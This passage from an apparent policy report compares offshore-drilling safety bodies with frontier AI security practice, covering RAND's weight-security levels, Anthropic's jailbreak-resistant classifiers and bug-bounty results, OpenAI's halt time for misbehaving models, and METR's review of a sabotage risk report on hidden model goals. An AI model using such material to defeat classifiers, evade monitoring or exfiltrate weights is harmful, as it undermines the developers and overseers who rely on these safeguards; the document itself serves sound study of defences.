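The commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO to supplement government regulation. Oil companies had as much reason as nuclear companies to fear each other's accidents, and they could easily afford inspections. The government was unlikely ever to match their expertise, partly because it paid its staff less. But it controlled access to the seabed, so it could have made membership a condition of drilling there, which would have been a much stronger sanction than any in Responsible Care.

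But the commission expected an oil industry institute to be harder to run than INPO. Nuclear companies operated a small number of known designs at fixed sites, while drillers kept moving to new places and adopting new technology. Oil companies ranged from global giants to small independents, and their executives would want assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, who headed the offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal proprietary technology to competitors. Frontier AI developers are more like drillers than nuclear companies in most of these respects, although there are far fewer AI developers than drillers.

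The commission kept the idea despite these obstacles. It pointed out that nuclear companies had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. The quotation in its chapter title, "Safety is not proprietary", came from ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, who said his company shared its best practices with others. The commission's firmest condition was that the new institute must be separate from API, because a lobbying body could not credibly police the companies it represented.

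### The Center for Offshore Safety

In March 2011, API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its units. API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), a chapter in a book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz. API members that operate offshore must join, but other companies can stay out. In March 2021, the Center had 18 members, including 11 of the roughly 60 companies operating in US waters.

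The regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), has nevertheless given the Center an official role. Since 2010, BSEE has required every offshore operator to have a safety management system, based largely on an API standard. Outside auditors check these systems, and since June 2015 they have needed accreditation from the Center. API therefore ended up with more influence over offshore safety than it had before the disaster.

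BSEE found that accreditation made the audits more consistent. But a review of 52 management systems in the third round of audits, which ended in 2019, found that half of the deficiencies were failures by companies to carry out their own policies. This is close to the paper compliance that worried King and Lenox, and it persisted even with outside auditors. The review also criticised auditors for working through a checklist instead of concentrating on the riskiest operations.

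The 2023 chapter adds that the rules do little to keep auditors independent of the operators they audit. BSEE can shut down operations, but the few enforcement records it has published mostly concern missing paperwork. In 2013, for example, it ordered five operators to stop work because they had not submitted their audits and audit plans.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called in 2016 for an independent safety organisation that did no lobbying. The Center could become that organisation if it separated from API and all offshore companies had to join, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), Charlie Williams replied that he would love every company to join, but non-members could already use the Center's tools.

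Non-members can also compare themselves with some of the Center's published figures. In 2021, the operators that reported to it completed an average of 89% of their planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing, and the worst completed 72%. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) includes these figures without naming companies. An operator that completes 75% can see that it is near the bottom, although the figures depend on honest reporting.

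The Center's safety data are much less complete. Its members accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024, but its reports included only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths from 2020 to 2024, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. At least six of the nine missing deaths, including four in one helicopter crash, involved companies outside the Center. The numbers are small, but a voluntary group can easily miss the companies whose accidents matter most. At least one missing death, in 2024, occurred during work for a member, so gaps in membership don't explain all the omissions.

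It is unclear whether the Center has made drilling safer. The National Academies counted nine losses of well control in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021, and so few events make a trend hard to identify. Their 2023 report praised the Center's creation but found that the available measures could not yet quantify the industry's overall risk, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*.

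### SafeOCS and its confidentiality law

BSEE also pays for SafeOCS, a separate system that opened in May 2015 to take confidential reports of near misses. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics, rather than BSEE or API, collects the reports and publishes combined results. Like NASA in aviation, the statistics bureau has no power to punish the companies that report to it.

The legal protection is stronger than that for airlines. According to SafeOCS's *Latest Updates*, a federal confidentiality law bars the statistics agency from giving identifiable data to the public, BSEE or other government agencies. JPT, an oil industry magazine, reports that the data the agency receives are also exempt from subpoenas, discovery in lawsuits and freedom of information requests. A court could presumably still order a company to produce its own copies.

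Confidential reporting need not be voluntary. Since 2016, BSEE's rules have required companies to report failures of certain safety equipment, and companies send these reports to the statistics agency. Participation has varied between the mandatory and voluntary parts of SafeOCS:

| Reports | Period | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory, well control equipment | Six months of 2016 | 14 of 20 active operators, 821 failures |
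| Mandatory, well control equipment | 2017 | 18 of 25 active operators, 1,129 failures |
| Voluntary pilot, near misses and other safety events | 2014 to 2017 | 9 companies |

The 18 operators that reported in 2017 drilled 90% of the new wells in the Gulf, so coverage looks good. But four of them sent in 82% of the reported failures while drilling only 33% of the wells. They therefore reported about nine times as many failures per new well as all the other operators combined:

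(82 ÷ 33) ÷ (18 ÷ 67) ≈ 9

Some of the difference may come from deepwater rigs, which have more complex equipment and accounted for most of the reports. The four companies may also have been more diligent about reporting. If so, a simple ranking based on reports would have made the most honest companies look the least safe.

Failures in the mandatory reports, adjusted for drilling activity, halved between 2016 and 2017, but it is hard to tell whether equipment improved or reporting got worse. BSEE cannot identify the companies that failed to file from the reports alone, because the confidentiality law hides companies' identities from the agency.

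The voluntary programme has had more trouble attracting companies. In July 2018, BSEE's director, Scott Angelle, said that participation in SafeOCS had risen from 3% to 59%, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. The 59% was probably a share of offshore activity, since nine companies would be only a small fraction of the industry. SafeOCS staff were still encouraging more companies to join in 2024.

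Reports under the mandatory programme have produced more detailed public lessons. In January 2026, SafeOCS published a study of failures between 2017 and 2024 in valves that shut off oil wells in an emergency. Its analysts worked with manufacturers to group valve models by shared design features so that engineers could compare how each type performed. The companies' failure reports stayed confidential.

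## RAND's security levels as a public benchmark built from private practice

Frontier AI already has one public benchmark that came largely from private knowledge, although it covers the theft of model weights and hardly touches misuse. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sets out five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, based on the strength of the attacker each should stop. The researchers, most of them at RAND, could not inspect companies or demand their records. Instead, they interviewed people who knew how the companies defended themselves and how criminals and spies operate, then described a hypothetical well-protected company at each level.

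Companies had begun to promise security in proportion to the danger of their models, but without agreeing on what that meant. RAND (2024) accepted that companies could not responsibly publish much of their security planning. But a policymaker who hears that a model is "secure" needs to know which attackers it is secure against.

The lead author, Sella Nevo, explained the focus on model weights to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Training a leading model had cost an estimated $78 million to $200 million, but anyone with the weights could run it for less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. A thief could also remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer's monitoring would no longer apply.

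### How interviews became a public text

RAND lists 32 interviews in its description of its method but gives the number as 31 in its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on disloyal employees.

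The report thanks 18 experts by name, including Anthropic's Jason Clinton, along with others who did not opt to be named, but it rarely says who held which opinion. For instance, some experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable, and the report does not say which companies the experts on each side came from.

*Securing AI Model Weights* first lists 38 ways to steal weights. The report usually required public evidence that someone had used a method successfully. It also accepted a method if several experts testified that it had been used and that the evidence was secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. If an expert thought a method infeasible but public evidence showed otherwise, the report followed the evidence.

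Experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 meant a single operation had at most a 20% chance of success, and 5 meant more than 80%. RAND circulated draft scores, held workshops where experts could debate them in person, and settled on a rough average.

RAND used the scores to help decide which level each security measure belonged in. If experts gave an attack method a score of 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 3 for a crime syndicate, the countermeasure would go into SL3, the first level meant to stop an attacker who scored above 1. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation, without a strict formula.

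Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore rest on very few opinions, which readers can't tell from the score itself. The problem is probably worst for attacks by states, since many of the national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most serious ones, a claim outsiders have to take on trust.

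### The five attackers and the five levels

RAND defines each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind one operation. The figures are rough upper limits, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
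| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security review |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | No direct reading of weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, four independent layers |
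| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Insiders do not fit the budget column, because a senior researcher may have little money or hacking skill but already has access that an outsider would spend months trying to get. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though some of the measures differ.

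RAND also claims less for its highest level. It says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely" stop their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

Each of RAND's security levels is a goal, and the list of measures for it is RAND's estimate of the minimum a company would need to reach it. A company could reach the goal in another way, as it could with Britain's 1972 noise limit. But a meter can check compliance with a noise limit, while no instrument can show whether a data centre would withstand an attack by ten professionals over several months.

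### What SL3 requires

SL3 is the first level designed to protect a company from its own employees. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines not used for less secure work. Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. They can use software the security team has checked, work on a sealed-off network, or run their own code on a server that releases very little data.

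RAND suggests that a researcher using such a server might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to extract a 1-terabyte model. Companies should still leave a wide margin when they set the limit, because even part of a model might be useful to a thief.

SL3 also caps the number of people with each kind of access. At most 100 may run their own code on the restricted server, 50 may use the sealed-off network and 20 may copy the weights. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave a simple reason for keeping such numbers low. Suppose that 50 employees have full access, and the company is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is only about 36%:

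0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 20 employees the chance rises to about 67%, which is still poor odds for something worth hundreds of millions of dollars. SL3 therefore also requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy.

Under the physical measures, anyone walking from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and guards search the premises frequently, perhaps every hour. The company checks all employees' backgrounds and rescreens those with access to sensitive systems every six months. Its security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger.

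Finally, the company pays an outside team to attack the system. The team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can test what an insider could do. It tests the two layers of defence separately, and if either fails, the company treats the whole system as having failed.

An inspector could check many of these measures quickly. Others need judgement. For example, RAND asks for an "elite" outside team with "substantial funding" without giving a figure for either. The list is still far more specific than a promise of robust security. It has the clear scope and specification that HSE looks for, although no regulator seems to have recognised it as good practice.

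### Why RAND called its benchmarks preliminary

RAND said that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they would probably need correcting. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and some slightly less. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

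RAND published some of its doubts alongside the measures themselves. For example, SL3 includes decoy files that raise an alarm when opened, but RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. A company that knows this can spend its money elsewhere.

Some of the numbers also fit together badly. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people, but this adds nothing for a developer with over 2,000 employees, because SL3's 5% rule already requires a larger team. Publication helps to correct mistakes like this because anyone can find them.

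RAND explained its choice of how much detail to include mainly in terms of usefulness. General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. This makes them easy to adapt, but two companies following the same framework can disagree widely about what would stop a given attacker. With a rigid checklist, a company may meet every requirement and still neglect a danger specific to its own systems. RAND leaned towards the checklist because a theft could harm people far beyond the company.

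It probably also helped that RAND described imaginary companies. Readers learn that an SL3 company should have two independent layers of defence, but not what any real company's layers are. A security chief can therefore compare RAND's list with their own, and the list gives little help to an attacker.

RAND's benchmark is public, but a company that follows it can disclose less about its own security at each higher level. At SL4, the company must treat important details of how it protects its model weights as sensitive and avoid discussing them outside secure places. It also runs some monitoring that most of its employees cannot see.

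### How developers and the EU used the levels

Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on RAND's work in their safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what protections they will adopt as their models become more capable. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 listed the RAND report among the guidance that its security should follow where appropriate, but Anthropic kept its own scale. In May 2025 it activated protections that it calls ASL-3, which are not equivalent to RAND's SL3. The two are aimed at many of the same attackers, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, while RAND's third class of attacker explicitly includes a senior member of the research team.

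Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in its February 2025 framework, which recommended security generally in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. The framework also warned that one developer's security would be worth much less if other developers did not match it. The recommendations did not indicate what level the company had reached.

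The EU came close to writing a RAND level into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The third draft, from March 2025, asked developers to meet at least the SL3 goal or an equivalent. The final version, published that July, dropped the label and let each developer define its own security goal. That goal must cover insiders and outsiders not working for a state, who are roughly the attackers SL3 covers. However, companies that set their own goals are harder to compare, which is the problem RAND had set out to solve.

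There is little public evidence of which security levels companies have reached. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent measures that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented, including programmes against disloyal insiders and tighter control over copies of the weights. Both are part of SL3, so the industry as a whole had evidently not reached that level. In 2026, the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies' security at broadly SL3. Another specialist placed most laboratories between SL2 and SL3, but said this was a guess.

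Readers should treat such estimates cautiously, even when they come from well-informed people. RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent locks and a forgotten, poorly protected copy of its weights would satisfy most of the SL3 list and could still have the model stolen.

### From the SL5 goal to a draft standard

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding that they need it.

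The task force published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It drew on a larger and more formal group than RAND did. About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators, while industry security leaders advised on strategy. The task force thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI by name in the draft, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

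The draft focuses on work that companies must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs. It calls for a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights are kept in smaller enclaves that run only approved code, and the physical connections are too slow for anyone to remove a whole model quickly.

This approach is mainly meant for a developer whose AI is close to automating AI research, and would be a strange way to run a public chatbot. An AI that capable could justify its cost through work inside the company. Using it only internally avoids the hardest problem RAND identified, which was protecting a model from the strongest states while it serves customers over the internet.

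Thiergart and colleagues call their document a standard, a word RAND avoided, but nobody could yet certify a company against it. Version 0.1 lists only SL5's additions and changes to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, and it leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. RAND's SL5 considered only the theft of weights, whereas this one is also meant to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage, so a developer that promises "SL5" will have to say which version it means.

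The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government powers, and whether any long-distance connection between data centres could withstand an attack by a leading state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that SL5 is impossible without government. Part of its argument is that each extra layer of protection costs the company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Developers may have good commercial reasons to reach SL3, but they stop having them well before SL5.

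According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a separate RAND report sets out four ways governments could get companies to adopt security standards, ranging from compulsory standards under federal regulation to voluntary partnerships.

### Levels for know-how

A developer can protect its model weights and still have the ideas behind them stolen. In July 2026, RAND published a second set of security levels, this one for AI know-how, in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The study keeps the five classes of attacker and defines five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, which build on the levels for weights. A company that thinks thieves are more interested in its weights than its know-how might protect the weights at level 4 and the know-how at level 2.

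RAND's method was slightly more systematic this time. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty experts, half of them attending in person, judged how feasible each method of theft was and how well the proposed measures would counter it. RAND compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. It also sought comments from people who attended the Frontier Model Forum, so the industry body helped refine a public text without having to publish anything of its own.

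Know-how is harder to contain because it exists in documents, conversations and people's memories. The main remedy is to divide it so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, this means telling only the teams that need to know. By ISL4, the company reviews what employees publish, restricts their foreign travel and screens them as they leave secure areas. ISL5 also bans remote work on the protected ideas and may require living quarters on site.

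These measures would make it much harder to share good practice. An AI developer at ISL4 could hardly lend its best safeguard engineers to inspect competitors, the way power companies lend staff to INPO. The developer could reduce this conflict between security and sharing by treating safeguard methods as less sensitive than ways of making models more capable, a choice RAND leaves to the company.

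### The missing verification

No frontier developer appears to have had its RAND level independently verified in public. RAND's benchmarks do not provide for such verification, because they borrow measures from several US government security schemes but leave out the official approval. SL3 refers to a defence certification that requires a formal assessment, but RAND says it means only the security measures. At SL4, a company should match a federal cloud security standard but does not necessarily need the certificate. At SL5, it needs protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, but not government accreditation.

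The 2026 draft has the same gap. It adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. Chemical companies similarly graded themselves in the early years of Responsible Care, although SL5's requirements are much more demanding.

RAND requires an external review from SL2 upwards, so a company that follows the benchmarks should already have reports from outsiders who tried to break in. It could publish the tester's name, the date, the level tested and the result without saying how the defences work. Even without those details, news of a failure might attract thieves while the company was making repairs, so a short delay would be reasonable. A pass would be better evidence than a guess, though it would mean only that one team did not get in.

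### Why misuse safeguards are harder to write up

RAND's benchmarks show that protection for model weights is much easier to specify than safeguards against misuse. SL3 sets the number of locked doors between a visitor and the machines. It also calls for a component that detects and blocks hostile inputs, similar to a misuse classifier, but describes it in one sentence and gives no catch rate or test. RAND warns that AI-specific defences are new, change quickly and are less reliable than most of the other measures. It left out some AI-specific defences that had little supporting evidence.

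Security specialists have protected valuable files for decades, so RAND could draw on existing standards and on people who had defended against spies. Misuse classifiers for language models have no comparable history. Theft also has a fairly clear definition, because a thief either has a usable copy of the weights or does not. But a classifier has to separate a dangerous biology question from a student's homework, and reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line.

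Publishing security measures also harms the defender less when they protect a file, such as a model's weights. Honest customers never need access to the weights, so a company can shut almost everyone out and treat any stranger who tries to get in as suspicious. But a chatbot has to answer strangers, so someone probing its filter can look much like an ordinary user.

Developers could still borrow RAND's idea and grade misuse safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. The lowest level might hold against an amateur for a day, and a higher one against ten experts for a month. Independent testers could measure that effort with a shared confidential test. The levels would need to be redefined often, because a clever person can turn a month's work into a prompt that anyone can copy in seconds.

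## What AI developers publish about their safeguards and what they hold back

Misuse safeguards are hard to specify, but Anthropic has published a good deal about how its safeguards work. The best documented are its Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor each conversation with its chatbot, Claude, and end the conversation if it turns to subjects such as making chemical weapons. Anthropic has described them in research papers, in reports on its safety standards and in the system cards it releases with new models.

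### The 2025 classifier paper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains the method in enough detail for another developer to build something similar. Researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes sample conversations of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores Claude's reply as it appears, so it can stop the reply before it is finished.

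The paper reports that the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. It also reports that the classifiers increased refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 95% and 0.38% figures come from Anthropic's automated testing of a later version, not the early prototype used in the paper's most impressive test. In that test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions, so it would have annoyed many honest customers. Together, the two results don't show that any single version was both convenient to use and able to withstand hundreds of determined people.

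Sharma and colleagues also say in a footnote that they left out some details for security reasons. They do not list the omissions, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

### The cheaper classifier of 2026

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less computation. A probe checks every exchange, adding almost no computation, and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. This resembles the hypothetical two-stage classifier used as an example earlier.

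Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. The paper counts an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The results were as follows:

| Version | Computing cost compared with the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
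| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is the clearest gain. If the old design still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final one would add less than 1%:

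23.7% × 0.035 ≈ 0.8%

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. The new rate is 0.05%, and the old design's rate is 0.073% in their own table, but they compare the new rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. Two intermediate versions they tried also refused fewer requests than the final one.

The evidence that the final design is harder to defeat is also weak. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have expected to find about four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The paper also mentions in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

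Readers can make these criticisms only because Anthropic published the number of attempts as well as the rates. If it had just said that the new classifier was "the most robust yet", readers could not have checked the claim.

### The ASL-3 reports

In May 2025, Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 as part of its ASL-3 protections. It published two reports about them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers misuse. Anthropic says that the published version is redacted and that the full text has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses.

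The report gives several figures for the share of dangerous material that the classifiers blocked:

| Test | Share blocked |
| --- | --- |
| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |

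The low scores are not necessarily a bad sign, since Anthropic did not expect to block everything in WMDP or VCT, which both leave out the most dangerous questions. The spread in scores shows how much a blocking rate depends on the test used.

In the report, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which could mean as many as 36 to 73 days a year. A plaintiff's lawyer could use this forecast against the company, so fear of lawsuits evidently does not stop every awkward disclosure.

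Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes some of more than 100 new security controls for protecting model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. It says that 5.2% of employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the 5% specified in RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3).

Elsewhere, the second report is vaguer than the research paper published four months earlier. It describes the computation the classifiers require as "moderate" and gives no figure. Anthropic also withholds details of the attacks it worries about most, because describing them could encourage people to try them, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

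Sorted into the four layers of fact about a safeguard, these papers and reports disclose the following:

| Layer | What Anthropic published | What it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That it exists | Classifiers, later review of conversations, a bug bounty, exemptions for vetted users | Many of the new security controls |
| How it is built | The training method, the two-stage design | Some details, for security |
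| How well it performs | Blocking rates, refusals, testing effort | The computing cost of the version in use in May 2025 |
| Its exact settings | The weight given to each score, the share of traffic that gets a second check | The specific threats it prioritises |

Anthropic has been surprisingly open about how it builds its classifiers, the layer with the most commercial value. Its second ASL-3 report refers readers to the 2025 paper for implementation details. This may be partly because Anthropic loses little when a competitor copies a misuse filter, since customers rarely choose a chatbot because it refuses requests. If so, safeguards are less like trade secrets than developers' lawyers might assume.

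### What the 2026 system cards added

Anthropic now sells its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Comparing the two gives a new kind of performance figure, which measures how much safeguards hinder honest users. The blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A refusal rate would not have shown this gap, because a filter that interferes with a small share of conversations can do most of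 its damage to the hardest and most valuable work.

Other recent figures are harder to use. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", but that figure doesn't show how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no jailbreaks of critical severity, according to Anthropic's own grading.

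Anthropic briefly went further and hid a safeguard's operation from users. In the first version of its *System Card* for Fable 5, dated 9 June 2026, it announced limits on requests for help building frontier AI models and said these limits "will not be visible to the user". A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was incapable or the safeguard had intervened. Two days later, Anthropic revised this description in its *System Card* (2026) for the same model. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go to another Claude model, and Anthropic no longer treated the safeguard as different in nature from Fable's others.

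This kind of secrecy may not last long. In July, according to paddo, an outside testing company took a day to work out that a classifier was passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to a different model.

Anthropic also says little about when a model would need stronger protection. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that he could not tell what test result would have put the model over it. Publishing that cutoff would help outsiders check Anthropic's judgement and seems unlikely to help an attacker.

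### OpenAI's halt time and Google DeepMind's probes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for models at the stages of research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without access to the live internet, and it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The 35-second halt time would make a good benchmark, because an inspector could check it with a stopwatch and publishing it reveals almost nothing sensitive. But it is measured from the moment someone gives the order. If a monitor takes two hours to notice that a model is misbehaving, the halt time hardly matters, so an outsider would also want to know how quickly OpenAI detects misbehavior.

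Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing required by OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is close to the 23.7% for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, but the two systems do different jobs, so the figures are weak evidence of which company is more efficient.

OpenAI has also started to write guidance that other developers could follow. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, offers early "best practices" on technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. A British regulator would probably treat these practices as one company's high standard until other developers had commented on them. According to OpenAI (2026), its separate public framework for legal duties covers California's transparency law and the EU's Code of Practice.

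Google DeepMind has also published engineering details. In January 2026 its researchers released a paper on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing probes worked poorly on very long conversations and proposed designs that worked better. Their findings informed the probes Google uses in its Gemini models. Google DeepMind's reports on individual models focus more on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

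### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Both companies reported strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping to their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. On questions that tested whether models invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, but thought o3 was at least as well behaved as its own models in most respects.

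This was probably the closest competing AI developers had come to public peer review. Each company could see how its models did on tests it had not designed or trained for. But the exercise was much shallower than an INPO inspection, because neither company sent anyone to observe the other's staff at work.

The exercise also revealed little about misuse classifiers, because both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model to keep them from interfering with the tests. The results mostly reflect how well each company had trained its models to behave. A similar exercise with the classifiers switched on would be more useful for benchmarking safeguards, but also more sensitive, since each company would learn exactly where its competitor's filter failed.

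### What METR found behind the redactions

Anthropic tried another form of partial disclosure in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude might pursue goals of its own in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR both the redacted and full versions.

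METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the report's redactions as well as its argument. The redactions, which METR described as relatively small, concerned how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic's reasons were the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that one of these reasons applied to everything removed, and found the redactions justified on balance.

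METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. This may be the most valuable part of the review for outside readers, who could otherwise wonder whether whole paragraphs had been cut from passages that looked complete.

Only one set of redactions affected METR's conclusions. It covered how much larger Opus 4's training had been than that of earlier models, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material for the public, and Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase and some details of how the two models differed. METR agreed that the estimate itself should stay private.

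Besides checking the redactions, METR saw internal evidence, questioned key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, although it could not publish the answers. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in places, particularly about how reliably it could catch a model hiding its intentions.

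The arrangement still depends on trust, because METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and its methods would not have caught a company that set out to deceive it. METR also weighed the redactions against the public's interest in transparency, which differs somewhat from other developers' interest in better safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of training data is itself a safeguard, and a competitor might have learned something useful from the details. METR thought publishing any of the redacted material would do little for transparency or safety, or even do harm, but it did not discuss the filtering separately.

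Anthropic has since made outside review of redacted reports a regular practice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on both redactions and external review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the full text. For another review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that were withheld from the public.

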